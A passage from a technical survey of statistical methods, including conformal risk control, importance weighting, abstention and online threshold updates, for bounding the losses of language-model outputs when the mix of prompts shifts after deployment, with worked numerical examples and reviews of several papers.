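where Ψ is never negative and averages 1. Equal weight everywhere gives the expected loss. All the weight at one β gives V(β) itself, which finance calls *value at risk*. Equal weight above β and none below gives the average loss on the worst outputs, or *conditional value at risk*.

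The simplest limit on the curve comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method. With probability 1 − δ, the share of calibration losses at or below a threshold t exceeds the true share by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), for all t at once. This is Hoeffding's margin again, 0.034 for 1,000 examples at 90% confidence. The true median is then at most the 53.4th percentile of the calibration losses, and the expected loss in the running example is at most 0.334, as before. The operator can bound any number of these summaries without a further correction.

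Bounds on the tail are looser. For the worst tenth of outputs, a margin of 3.4 percentage points means assuming a loss of 1 on about a third of those outputs. Zollo and colleagues therefore also use the Berk–Jones method, which is harder to compute.

A bound on V(0.9) guarantees that 90% of answers have a loss below the stated number, which C-RAG's printed proposition only appeared to do. Zollo and colleagues bound the curve from both sides, so they can also bound differences between groups, such as the gap in median loss between male and female users. They can bound the Gini coefficient too, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every output has the same loss and approaches 1 when a few outputs account for nearly all of the loss.

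They tried three applications without any shift:

- **Code.** CodeLlama-7b wrote ten programs for each task, and the loss was 0 if any of them passed all the tests. Over 100 trials with 500 calibration tasks each, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound on expected loss was tighter than Hoeffding's and close to the measured average.
- **Chat.** They scored 20 candidate instructions for the model Flan-T5-XXL on 3,500 messages. The requirement was a toxicity score of at most 0.05 on 92.5% of responses, with 95% confidence. The instructions with the best helpfulness score broke this limit on test data, while the most helpful of those that passed kept to it.
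- **Medical questions.** Falcon-40B summarised patients' questions, with 500 for calibration and a limit of 0.33 on the Gini coefficient. The instructions that passed spread the loss more evenly but gave a slightly worse average.

### From scored old prompts to unscored new ones

The motivating case for covariate shift is a hospital that wants a model to summarise its doctors' notes. Its scored summaries come from another hospital, and its own notes, which are unscored, have a different seasonal mix of diagnoses. The procedure for bounding the model's losses on those notes has four steps.

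Zollo and colleagues first estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones. If the two are equally common in training and the classifier gives a prompt a probability c of being new, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c). For a long question in the example, the right probability is 5/6, which gives a weight of 5. They use an existing technique, which assumes that both distributions are smooth, to compute an interval for each prompt's weight. With probability 1 − δ_w, all the intervals contain the true weights. They use the midpoint of each interval as the estimated weight.

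Rejection sampling keeps each calibration example with probability w/b, where w is the example's weight and b is at least the largest weight. With b = 5, it keeps every long question and, on average, one short question in nine, so about 200 of the 1,000 examples remain, half of them long. These can be treated as ordinary draws from the new distribution, and the simple Hoeffding bound on them is 0.376. This is tighter than the bound from scaling Hoeffding's range by 5, even though rejection sampling discards four-fifths of the data.

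The procedure then bounds the loss curve on the examples it kept. Finally, it corrects for uncertainty in the weights. If ε is the width of the widest interval, the share of losses at or below any threshold could be lower than the bound suggests by up to

ε / (1 − ε).

This adds at most the same amount to the bound on the expected loss. The printed formula takes the smaller of the corrected share and zero, which would make the limit useless. It should take the larger. The correction is also about twice as large as necessary, because the true weight can differ from the midpoint by at most half the interval's width.

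When weights are large, keeping this correction small takes many prompts. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new prompts, a 95% interval for the weight of a long question would run from about 4 to 6, but the method returns a result only if the interval's width is below 1. Reducing the correction to 0.05 would take roughly 1.7 million prompts from each distribution, or over 400,000 with the halved interval, though the prompts wouldn't need scores.

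Again, knowing the categories makes the problem much easier. If the operator counts the long questions among 1,000 new prompts and finds that half are long, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true share is at most 0.539. A share of 0.539 instead of 0.5 raises the expected loss by only 0.015.

Zollo and colleagues tested the procedure on hostile messages. They had 40,000 scored messages from a general collection of chatbot requests and 38,961 unscored messages that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They wanted a 90% bound on the median toxicity of the responses to the hostile messages.

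| Median toxicity of responses to hostile messages | |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Bound that corrects for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on test data | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was too low by only 0.00005, while the corrected bound was nearly 19 times the measured value. Most toxicity scores are probably so small that a score a few percentile points above the median is several times as large. This single comparison shows that the procedure can run on real text, but it gives little evidence of how often the uncorrected bound would fail.

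The experiment's design almost guaranteed that the covariate shift assumption held. The model was fixed, its output involved no randomness, and an automatic scorer called Detoxify computed the loss from the response, so each message always had the same loss. However, Detoxify scores only the wording of the response. One response printed in the paper politely offers help with poisoning a water supply and contains nothing that a scorer of offensive language would be likely to flag.

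### Was C-RAG the first?

*Prompt Risk Control* appeared in November 2023, a few months before C-RAG. It gives high-probability bounds on a family of risk measures, including the expected loss, for any bounded loss on generated text, monotone or not. Its extension to covariate shift applies to the whole family. Kang and colleagues' claim that C-RAG gives the first guarantee for general bounded losses under shift is therefore too broad.

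C-RAG's guarantee deals specifically with retrieval. It covers changes in the answers as well as the prompts and needs no data from the new distribution, but the operator has to supply a radius that limits the size of the shift. Zollo and colleagues need no radius, but they do need a sample of the new prompts. They showed in theory that their method can bound an expected loss under shift, but they did not test this, since their only experiment with shifted data concerned a median.

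### Weighting without throwing data away

In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) extended *Learn then Test* by weighting the calibration losses directly. They tested the method on synthetic fraud detection, where they limited false alarms while trying to miss as little fraud as possible, and on image classification. It was consistently less conservative than methods based on rejection sampling, so it missed less fraud and gave smaller sets of labels. By contrast, rejection sampling beat the scaled Hoeffding bound on the short and long questions. Which approach is less conservative depends on the inequality and on whether the heavily weighted examples also have high losses.

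Like *Learn then Test*, the method does not need a monotone loss, and it extends to error rates among selected outputs. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) gives a weighted guarantee that holds on average and covers only answered prompts.

For non-monotone losses, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* proves a weighted guarantee on the average. When choosing among m settings, the expected loss can exceed the target by up to

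W × [ √( ln(2m)/(2n) ) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))) ],

plus a term that vanishes quickly if the last setting on the list is comfortably safe under Q. With 100 settings and 1,000 examples, the main term is 0.056 without a shift and 0.28 when the largest weight is 5. Reducing 0.28 to 0.05 would take about 32,000 examples. The scaled Hoeffding bound with Bonferroni's correction has a margin of 0.29 for the same 100 settings, so the stronger, high-probability promise costs hardly any more.

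Operators often add calibration data over time and recompute the setting as they go. A guarantee that holds with 90% probability at one sample size does not hold with 90% probability across all of them. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that, under mild conditions, if an operator keeps recomputing with the usual margins, the expected loss will exceed the target again and again, with probability 1. They prove that the margin must shrink no faster than √(ln ln n / n) to prevent this, and they construct a margin that shrinks at that rate. With probability 1 − δ, this margin keeps the expected loss at or below the target at every sample size.

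Their version for shifted data requires known weights but no limit on the largest. Writing w̄ for the average weight in the calibration set and S for the sum of the squared weights, the margin is

1 − w̄ + (1.44/n) √( S × [ 2 ln(log₂(S/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)) ] ),

where m is now a constant that the operator fixes in advance, no larger than S. The part 1 − w̄ corrects for an unlucky mix. If only 80 of the 1,000 calibration questions had been long, the weights would average 0.91, and the formula would treat the missing 0.09 as pure loss.

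With 100 long questions and m = 1,000, the margin is 0.163. Scaling the range in Hoeffding's inequality gives a slightly larger margin, 0.17, and that bound is valid at only one sample size. Hultberg and colleagues derive a version for a single sample size that gives about 0.134. They require a monotone loss to choose a setting, but the same inequality directly bounds the expected loss of one fixed setting.

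They tested the method under shift on a simulated regression problem with exact weights. The error rate approached its 10% target much more slowly than without a shift. They did not test the method on a language model, and they left misspecified weights as an open problem.

### What happens when the weights are wrong

Suppose the estimated weights ŵ average 1 under P, as true weights do. Reweighting with them gives the expected loss under some third distribution, Q̂, and the total variation argument covers the remaining step:

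R_Q ≤ R_Q̂ + TV(Q̂, Q) = R_Q̂ + ½ E_P|ŵ − w|.

An error in the weights therefore acts like a second, smaller shift. If the operator expects long questions to be 40% of the new traffic when they are actually 50%, the estimated weight for long questions is 4 and the estimated expected loss is 0.26. With 1,000 examples and separate averages, the bound is 0.308, which is still above the true loss of 0.30 because of the margin for sampling error. With 10,000 examples, the bound drops to 0.275, which is below the true loss and therefore false. When the weights underestimate the loss, more calibration data again makes the bound more likely to be false, although more unscored prompts from the new traffic would improve the weights.

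| Guarantee | What it requires of the weights | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues | Every true weight lies in its interval | Nothing while the intervals hold; if they miss, the bound can be too low |
| Almeida and colleagues | Known weights, or estimates with an assumed accuracy | The guarantee is only as good as the assumed accuracy |
| *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* | Known weights with a known maximum | Shifts the estimated loss by up to E_P\|ŵ − w\|; no finite-sample guarantee for estimates |
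| Hultberg and colleagues | Exactly known weights | An estimate that is too low eventually breaks the guarantee, as the margin shrinks towards zero |

Even methods that handle the uncertainty correctly can lose most of their usefulness. In 1,024 simulated configurations, Liu and colleagues audited their certificate for systems that decline some prompts. It could certify 583 configurations with exact weights but only 8 with estimated weights, and its guarantee held in both cases. A plug-in method without such a guarantee violated its limits significantly often in 662 configurations.

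Clipping very large weights steadies the estimate but biases it, usually downwards, because it discounts the very prompts that calibration under-represents. An operator can keep the bound valid by treating the weight that clipping removes as a loss of 1:

R_Q ≤ E_P[ min(w, c) L ] + the share of Q that clipping removes.

The same device handles wholly new prompts, which add their share of the traffic to the bound.

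Reweighting the prompts cannot correct for a change in the answers. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) proposes using weights for the change in inputs and a worst-case allowance for the change in outcomes given the inputs. That paper constructs prediction intervals, but the approach also applies to expected loss. Suppose the operator has reached the bound of 0.36 for right-or-wrong answers by separate averaging, and allows a Hellinger radius of 0.1 for changes in the answers. The formula sin²(φ + θ) then gives a bound of 0.50. A single radius large enough to cover both changes would give 0.63.

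### Estimating weights while the system runs

A classifier trained once, before launch, gives a fixed set of weights, but the mix of prompts may keep changing. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates the weights after every prompt, without anyone having to check the model's answers.

CoFact splits a response into separate claims and scores how likely each is to be true. It then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. The loss is 1 if any false claim remains and 0 otherwise, so raising the threshold never increases it. In one example, the prompt asks what Visual Studio Code is, and the filter removes "open-source" from the model's description but keeps most of the rest.

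Each calibration response has a lowest safe threshold, just high enough to remove all its false claims. For a new prompt, CoFact weights the calibration responses by their estimated importance and picks a threshold that would have been safe for 90% of the total weight. The new prompt's own weight counts as a failure, as in the weighted rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues. With exact weights, the probability of keeping a false claim would be at most 10%, averaged over calibration sets.

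To estimate the weights, Hu and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each weight is a linear function of numerical features of the prompt and response. They run several estimators at once, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, and restart each when its lifetime ends. Estimators with short lifetimes react quickly to a sudden change, while those with long lifetimes are steadier when little is changing. CoFact combines the estimators according to how well each has performed so far.

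Because the weights cover responses as well as prompts, the method could in principle work for a new model whose responses resemble some in the calibration set. It cannot correct for a change in the facts, which would make the calibration labels out of date.

The theorem limits how far the average rate of responses with a false claim, over T prompts, can be from the 10% target. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap is at most

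max{ (V_T/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2) } + n^(−1/2),

where V_T adds up the changes in the distribution of inputs from one step to the next. The limit approaches zero only if V_T grows more slowly than T. If the mix keeps changing by the same amount at every step, V_T/T stays constant and the limit doesn't shrink, however long the system runs. Since the result leaves the constants unspecified, an operator cannot use it to calculate a certified number before launch. It also assumes that the log-linear model of the weights is correct.

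Hu and colleagues simulated four patterns of shift in two collections, answers to medical questions (MedLFQA) and short biographies (WikiData). They repeated each 2,000-step run five times. They compared CoFact with an unweighted filter and with a conditional filter, whose guarantee is designed to hold within subgroups of prompts. The target was for 90% of responses to contain no false claim.

| Range over the four patterns | Responses with no false claim | Claims kept |
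|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA, unweighted | 80.8–82.8% | 91.0–91.2% |
| MedLFQA, conditional | 93.7–94.9% | 36.4–40.0% |
| MedLFQA, CoFact | 89.4–90.0% | 71.4–71.8% |
| WikiData, unweighted | 87.5–88.4% | 78.0–78.2% |
| WikiData, conditional | 71.6–72.6% | 90.9–91.0% |
| WikiData, CoFact | 89.5–89.7% | 74.8–74.9% |

CoFact came within about half a percentage point of the target in all eight cases but fell slightly short in seven. Those shortfalls are compatible with its theorem, which allows a gap on either side of the target. On the medical questions, CoFact reached the target by deleting more than a quarter of all claims, while the unweighted filter deleted about 9%.

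These simulations suit the method because each test distribution mixed the same two base distributions, and the test examples came from the same collection as the calibration set. For a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues built WildChat+ from real users' messages to a chatbot. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half, and the topics changed noticeably over the period. CoFact was below the target for the first 50 prompts and came close to it only after about 150, while the unweighted filter stayed below it throughout. Users who sent those early prompts had less protection than the target specified, and the operator could not have known when the weights had adapted to the new topics without checking the answers.

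*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) addresses the case where the system's own decisions affect the data it receives later. For instance, a chatbot that handles legal questions badly may stop receiving them. The paper's weights account for this dependence, but they too work only if the operator can quantify the shift.

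## Can a system keep the guarantee by declining to answer?

A system can also respond to a shift by choosing which prompts to answer. It gives each answer a confidence score, sends the answer if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise declines, perhaps passing the prompt to a person. If the new prompts are harder, it can decline more of them. The guarantee then has to cover the answers that users receive.

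### Loss among answered prompts

Let A be 1 if the system answers a prompt and 0 if it declines. The *expected loss among answered prompts* is

R_A = E[ L × A ] / E[ A ].

Suppose a system answers half its prompts, with an average loss of 0.20 on those. If each declined prompt counts as a loss of 0, the average loss over all prompts is 0.10, but the people who get answers still face an average loss of 0.20. A bound on the average of L × A over all prompts is therefore not a bound on R_A.

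Raising the threshold lowers both the numerator and the denominator of R_A, so R_A can rise or fall and the methods for monotone losses do not apply. For one fixed threshold, Hoeffding's formula still works if n counts only the answered calibration examples. If the system answers 500 of 1,000 examples, the margin at 90% confidence is 0.048, compared with 0.034 if it answers all of them.

A more flexible approach uses the fact that R_A is at most α exactly when

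E[ (L − α) × A ] ≤ 0.

This is a plain average of a quantity between −α and 1 − α, so the usual inequalities apply, with or without importance weights.

By the same rearrangement, if the total variation distance is at most t and the system answers a share c of prompts under P, a shift can raise R_A by up to t/c. A distance of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the bound for a system that answers everything, 0.10 for one that answers half its prompts and 0.50 for one that answers a tenth. Declining more prompts can lower the loss, but it also increases the amount by which an arbitrary shift can raise R_A.

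### The abstention floor

Kotte proves a minimum for the share of prompts that a system must decline. Let μ be the expected loss if the system answered everything, and p the share it does answer. If R_A is at most α, the answered prompts contribute at most αp to μ. The declined prompts contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. So

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

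The largest model in the study, with 72 billion parameters, had μ = 0.24 when extracting names from news articles. To meet a target loss of 0.10, it must decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of the prompts. If a shift raises μ to 0.30, this minimum rises to 0.20/0.90, or 22.2%. If the system still declined only 15.6%, its average loss on the prompts it answered would be at least 0.171, however much calibration data it had.

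A system can reach the floor only if its losses include enough complete failures and its confidence score ranks those failures below all other answers. With right-or-wrong answers and a perfect score, it would decline 15.6 of every 100 prompts, all of which it would have answered wrongly. That leaves 8.4 wrong answers among 84.4, or 10%. If the score were random, the loss among answered prompts would stay at 0.24 whatever share the system declined, and it could meet the target only by answering nothing.

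Real scores are in between. Kotte measured how well several scores separated good outputs from bad ones on the same news articles, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score based on the model's word probabilities averaged 0.54 across models. Agreement among ten sampled outputs averaged 0.71, but it requires ten extra runs of the model.

### How often a threshold earned a certificate

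The strict targets in Kotte's 716 combinations ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. Most of the combinations that received a certificate had losses that varied little.

| Combinations certified | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| Variance of loss below 0.1 (88) | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Variance of loss 0.1 or more (628) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

At a target of 0.10, the only task that had a certificate at every model size was filling in fields from a document in a fixed format, where the average loss was about 0.03 and there was little need to decline. For open-domain questions from Natural Questions, the floor was 82% for the smallest model and 67% for the largest. Relaxing the target to 0.40 allowed certificates for 28% of the combinations in name extraction, 19% in multiple-choice questions and 13% in question answering.

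The search procedure may also have contributed to the failures at strict targets, which Kotte attributes mainly to the floor. The floor only requires a system to decline some prompts, and declining 15.6% would be acceptable in many applications. The search tests thresholds in a fixed order, starting at the highest one that leaves at least 20 answered calibration examples. At a target of 0.10, the Hoeffding test needs 150 answered examples to pass even if every answer is right, and the betting test needs about 50. If the first threshold leaves too few, the search ends before it reaches any threshold that could pass.

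The certificates obtained were reliable on data from the same distribution. No certified combination exceeded its target on the test data in the main split, and only one did in any of five splits. When the data came from a different collection, most thresholds missed the target.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested certified thresholds on kinds of shift that were absent from calibration. Small language models chose from lists of options or declined to answer, and the target error rate was 10%. The error rate exceeded the target in 3–5 of 27 tests when the threshold was applied to a score trained to predict errors, and in 5–15 when it was applied to the model's highest option probability. One shift removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong and the lowest possible error rate was 100%.

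The score did not include the distance between a prompt and the familiar data, because that distance was an unreliable sign of error. Some unfamiliar prompts were easy, and the model gave confident wrong answers to some knowledge questions that resembled the familiar data.

### SCoRE

In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Tian Bai and Ying Jin present SCoRE, a method that decides whether to answer each prompt and can use importance weights. The simpler of its two average guarantees limits E[L × A], which counts declined prompts as zero loss. The other limits the average loss among the answers in a batch of prompts.

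SCoRE starts from a prediction s of the loss L on each prompt. It turns s and the calibration losses into an *e-value*, a nonnegative number E for which the mean of E × L is at most 1. The system answers (A = 1) if E is at least 1/α and otherwise declines (A = 0). When it answers, αE is at least 1, and when it declines, L × A is 0. In both cases L × A is at most αE × L, which has a mean of at most α. Bad predictions make the system decline more but do not break this guarantee.

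To construct E, suppose someone knew the new prompt's loss. Add up the losses on all the prompts, old and new, whose predicted loss is below a cutoff. If the cutoff treats all n + 1 prompts alike, the new prompt contributes on average a share 1/(n + 1) of this total. A valid e-value is therefore (n + 1) divided by the total if the new prompt is below the cutoff, and 0 otherwise. As the new loss is unknown, SCoRE tries every value from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest result. For the simpler guarantee, this reduces to answering when

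[ 1 + total calibration loss on prompts with predictions up to s ] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This is the rule from *Conformal Risk Control* applied to L × A. With μ = 0.24, α = 0.10 and uninformative predictions, the system answers about 41% of prompts, and the loss among those answers is still 0.24.

For a batch of m new prompts, SCoRE works as follows:

1. For each cutoff, it estimates the loss among answers by dividing the calibration loss below the cutoff, per calibration prompt, by the share of the batch below the cutoff.
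2. It takes the highest cutoff at which this estimate is at most α.
3. It computes an e-value for each new prompt below the cutoff and gives the others 0.
4. It finds the largest k for which at least k prompts have e-values of m/(αk) or more, and answers those prompts.

Suppose there are n = 1,000 calibration prompts and m = 100 new prompts, with α = 0.10. The cutoff includes 40 of the new prompts and 400 of the calibration prompts, whose losses total 38. If the cutoff is the same for every possible value of the unknown loss, each of the 40 new prompts has an e-value of 1,001/39, or about 25.7. With k = 40, the e-values must be at least 100/(0.1 × 40) = 25, so the system answers all 40.

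A batch with no answers counts as zero loss. If the system answered nothing in half the batches, the average loss in the others could be 0.20 without breaking a limit of 0.10. Empty batches matter less when batches are large, but when each batch is a single prompt, the two guarantees are identical. A chatbot that has to reply to each prompt immediately therefore has only the simpler guarantee, which does not limit the loss among its answers.

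Under covariate shift, SCoRE multiplies each calibration loss by its importance weight and replaces n + 1 by the sum of the weights, including the new prompt's own. The simpler guarantee then leads to the rule

[ w(x) + Σ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ over prompts with predictions up to s ] / [ w(x) + Σ w(Xᵢ) ] ≤ α.

If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and α is 0.10, the system declines any prompt whose weight is above 111, including every wholly new one. The earlier weighted rule's guarantee depended on the assumption that its most cautious setting was safe for such prompts. Here the most cautious setting is to decline, which has zero loss by definition.

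Both guarantees are exact when the weights are known, but Bai and Jin prove them only in the limit of large samples when the weights are estimated. SCoRE met its targets when they estimated the weights for drug candidates under an artificial shift. It also met them when selecting machine-written radiology reports with only 100 calibration reports, but that test had no shift.

### Requiring a minimum share of answers

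A system can satisfy a limit on the loss among its answers by answering almost nothing. Liu and colleagues rule this out by requiring a minimum share of answers, β. Their procedure searches a fixed list of thresholds for one that meets both requirements, then either certifies it or withholds the certificate.

The two requirements may be incompatible. The history assistant, for example, has a loss of 0.2 on questions about people and 0.7 on questions about dates, with a target of 0.30. Under the original mix, it can answer every question and still meet the target. When dates rise to half the questions, it can answer all the questions about people but only a quarter of those about dates, so the largest share it can answer falls from 100% to 62.5%. Kotte's floor alone would have allowed 78.6%, because it assumes that the system can decline prompts whose loss is 1.

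Certification gets harder as β approaches the largest feasible share. Write s now for the gap between them, and κ for the amount by which the loss on the last prompts admitted exceeds α. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the procedure with known weights needs about

β/(κs)² scored calibration examples and β/s² unscored new prompts.

The first number is how many scored examples are needed to test the loss. Answering a share of prompts that is s below the largest feasible share leaves a reserve of only κs to absorb sampling error in that test. The second number is how many prompts are needed to measure the share answered, and these don't have to be scored. In the history example, κ is 0.4. Requiring the system to answer 60% of prompts leaves a gap of 0.025 below the largest feasible share and takes on the order of 6,000 scored examples and 1,000 unscored prompts. Requiring 50% takes about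 200 scored examples and 30 unscored prompts.

### Why bounded weights are not enough

Liu and colleagues prove their impossibility result for limited but unknown weights by comparing two worlds that produce nearly the same data. Both α and β are 0.5.

In both worlds, a quarter of the prompts are fairly safe, with an expected loss of 0.47. Another 44% are bad, with an expected loss of 0.75. The remaining 31% fall into many tiny groups, arranged in pairs. A coin toss decides which group in each pair has an expected loss of 0.75 and which has 0.25. The thresholds admit the safe prompts first, then the pairs, then the bad prompts, so the system has to answer some prompts from the pairs to reach 50%.

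| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the group with loss 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weight of the group with loss 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss on the pairs after the shift | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Loss among answers to the safe prompts and the pairs | 0.417 | 0.556 |

In the first world a valid certificate exists. In the second, every threshold that answers half the prompts has a loss above 0.5.

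Scored calibration examples show which group in a pair has the higher loss, and unscored new prompts show which group has become more common. The operator can connect these facts only for a pair with both kinds of data. For any sample sizes, the proof uses so many pairs that such a pair almost never occurs. A procedure that issued a certificate more than half the time in the first world would therefore issue one more than a quarter of the time in the second, where every certificate is false, but the guarantee allows false certificates at most one time in eight.

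The difficulty disappears if the weights are known or are constant within fixed categories, because one can then collect enough data of both kinds in each category. But if the prompts that become more common within a category are also the harder ones, the assumption of constant weights fails, and one can't detect this from the unscored prompts. Liu and colleagues simulated such a case, and the procedure issued false certificates.

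### The price of estimating the weights

The practical version of the procedure estimates each category's weight from counts of old and new prompts. It then uses separate data to test the weighted average of (L − α) × A, allowing for errors in the weights, and to put a lower limit on the share of prompts answered.

In the simulated audit, the number of certified configurations fell from 583 with known weights to 8 with estimated ones. In one setting, the version with known weights always issued a certificate once it had 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The two versions also differ in other ways, which account for some of this 64-fold gap. The number of categories also matters a great deal.

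| Certificates issued with estimated weights | 4 categories | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million examples | 100% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| About 4 million examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Few operators have a million scored answers, and four categories are a crude description of what people ask a chatbot.

Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on real questions. They calibrated on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and took the new prompts from NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. The system had to answer at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. They ran 1,000 resamples with each of two models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the procedure withheld the certificate all 2,000 times.

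They then used the NewsQA reference answers to estimate the share of questions each model could have answered at an error rate of 10%, which was 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. At a 20% limit, DeepSeek still reached only about 53%. Withholding the certificate was therefore right. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact certified Llama in 99.9% of resamples, even though 27.8% of Llama's answers were wrong.

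### What a rarely issued certificate is worth

The formal guarantee limits the probability that a run issues a false certificate, so runs that end without a certificate count as successes. At δ = 0.05, a procedure that issued certificates in only 5% of runs could satisfy the guarantee even if every certificate were false. With DeepSeek, the simpler method issued one certificate in 1,000 resamples, and that certificate was false, which is a failure rate of 0.1% under the formal definition.

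The theorem does not limit the fraction of issued certificates that are false, which is what an operator holding a certificate would rather know. Experiments can measure that fraction. In a separate simulation, the procedure with estimated weights issued 16,297 certificates, and none was false. This is good evidence for the procedure when the categories are right, but it cannot show that an operator's own categories are right.

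A withheld certificate, by contrast, provides almost no evidence that the requirements are out of reach. In the audit, the version with estimated weights certified none of at least 575 configurations that the version with known weights could certify. An operator who saw only the outcome could not tell whether the target was impossible or there was too little data. But the procedure also reports whether the loss test or the share test failed, which suggests whether to collect scored examples or unscored prompts. More data will not help if no threshold can meet both requirements.

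Kotte's floor can settle some of these cases with little data. A system can answer 60% of prompts with a loss of at most 0.10 only if μ is at most 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Suppose the operator scores the model's answers to 300 randomly chosen new prompts, including those the system would decline, and finds an average loss of 0.55. Hoeffding's margin is 0.062, so μ is at least 0.488 with 90% confidence. Because this exceeds 0.46, the operator can stop collecting data and either change the model or relax the requirements. An average below 0.46 would not settle whether the system can meet the requirements, because the confidence score might still rank the answers too poorly.

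## Can feedback after deployment replace an assumption about the shift?

If someone keeps scoring answers after deployment, the system can respond to an unpredicted rise in the loss. One approach adjusts the answering threshold after every prompt. Another tests the accumulated scores and allows a threshold only once the evidence for it is strong enough. Both need scores for the answers, whereas CoFact adapts during deployment using only the new inputs.

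### Raising the bar after an error

The best-known update rule is *adaptive conformal inference*. According to Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, Gibbs and Candès proved in 2021 that it keeps the long-run violation rate near the target for any sequence of data. Applied to declining, it works as follows. The system answers a prompt if its confidence score is at least λ. Let e be the loss if the system answered and 0 if it declined. After each prompt,

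new λ = old λ + γ(e − α),

where γ is now the step size. At a target of α = 0.10, a wrong answer raises λ by 0.9γ, while a correct answer or a declined prompt lowers it by 0.1γ. The table starts from λ = 0.60 and uses a large step, γ = 0.1, to make the changes visible.

| Prompt | Confidence | Outcome | e | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Answered, correct | 0 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.65 | Answered, wrong | 1 | 0.68 |
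| 3 | 0.66 | Declined | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.90 | Answered, wrong | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.70 | Declined | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.78 | Answered, partly wrong | 0.4 | 0.78 |

The system would have answered prompts 3 and 5 at the original threshold. It declined them because of the earlier errors.

Adding up the updates over T prompts cancels every threshold except the first and the last, which is why this is called a telescoping sum:

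λ_T − λ₀ = γ(e₁ + … + e_T − αT).

Dividing by γT gives

average of e = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(γT).

For the six prompts, this is 0.10 + 0.18/0.6 = 0.40, which matches the table.

Confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, so once λ is above 1 the system declines everything and λ falls again. Therefore λ never exceeds 1 + γ, and the average of e can exceed α by at most (1 + γ − λ₀)/(γT). Starting from λ = 0.5 with γ = 0.01, that excess is at most 0.051 after 1,000 prompts and 0.005 after 10,000. This limit has no δ and requires no assumption about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chooses every prompt.

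However, declined prompts count as zero loss here, as in the earlier averages over all prompts. Suppose the system declines the 18 prompts after the six in the table. Then λ returns to 0.60 and the average loss over all 24 prompts is exactly 0.10, but the four answers that users received still have an average loss of 0.60. In the long run, the average loss among answered prompts is roughly α divided by the share of prompts answered.

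The identity also guarantees little about the next hundred prompts. With γ = 0.01, the average of e over any hundred prompts is 0.10 plus the change in λ. If λ climbs from 0.5 to 1.0 over those prompts, the average was 0.60. A larger γ ends such a stretch sooner, but then a few unlucky errors can stop the system from answering prompts it would have got right.

A long run without errors can also delay the system's reaction to a shift. With γ = 0.01, 1,000 prompts without an error lower λ from 0.5 to −0.5. If every answer is wrong from then on, the system gives 56 wrong answers before λ returns to 0 and it can start to decline prompts. Keeping λ from falling below 0 avoids this delay and preserves the upper limit on the average.

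### Similar prompts or recent prompts?

When the mix of prompts keeps changing, it seems sensible to learn mainly from past prompts that resemble the new one. Opoku and Banahene tested whether this works better than using a simple window of recent prompts. Before each output, their method, PromptShift-CRC, sets a ceiling that the loss should exceed on only 10% of prompts. It computes the ceiling from past losses, giving more weight to similar prompts and relying more on recent prompts when none are similar. An online update raises the ceiling after the loss exceeds it and lowers it otherwise.

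The update provably controls the long-run violation rate regardless of the weights. Even a method with useless weights would therefore pass a test of the long-run average, so the evaluation looked at the first 150 prompts after each shift instead. One set of tests used simulated data, and in another GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations.

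| Violation rate just after a shift, target 0.10 | Simulated | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| PromptShift-CRC without the online update | 0.214 | 0.112 |
| Recent window with the update | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| PromptShift-CRC without similarity weights | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| PromptShift-CRC | 0.090 | 0.095 |

Most of the benefit comes from the online update. Removing the similarity weights hardly changes the result, and on the toxicity data a long window of recent data did slightly better than the full method, at 0.093. DtACI, an existing method that runs several step sizes at once and favours those that have worked best, reached 0.079 on the simulated data. Choosing the step size well seems to matter at least as much as choosing the weights.

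A higher ceiling always reduces violations, so comparing violation rates alone can mislead. Opoku and Banahene therefore also compared methods with equally high ceilings, and PromptShift-CRC was on average within 0.0055 of the recent-window method in every setting. They had decided in advance what result on one set of exam questions would count as evidence for the weights, and the weights did not achieve it. PromptShift-CRC's one advantage is that nobody has to choose a window length. The best window was the shortest one tried on the simulated data and the longest on the toxicity data, and PromptShift-CRC performed about as well as a middling choice of window on both.

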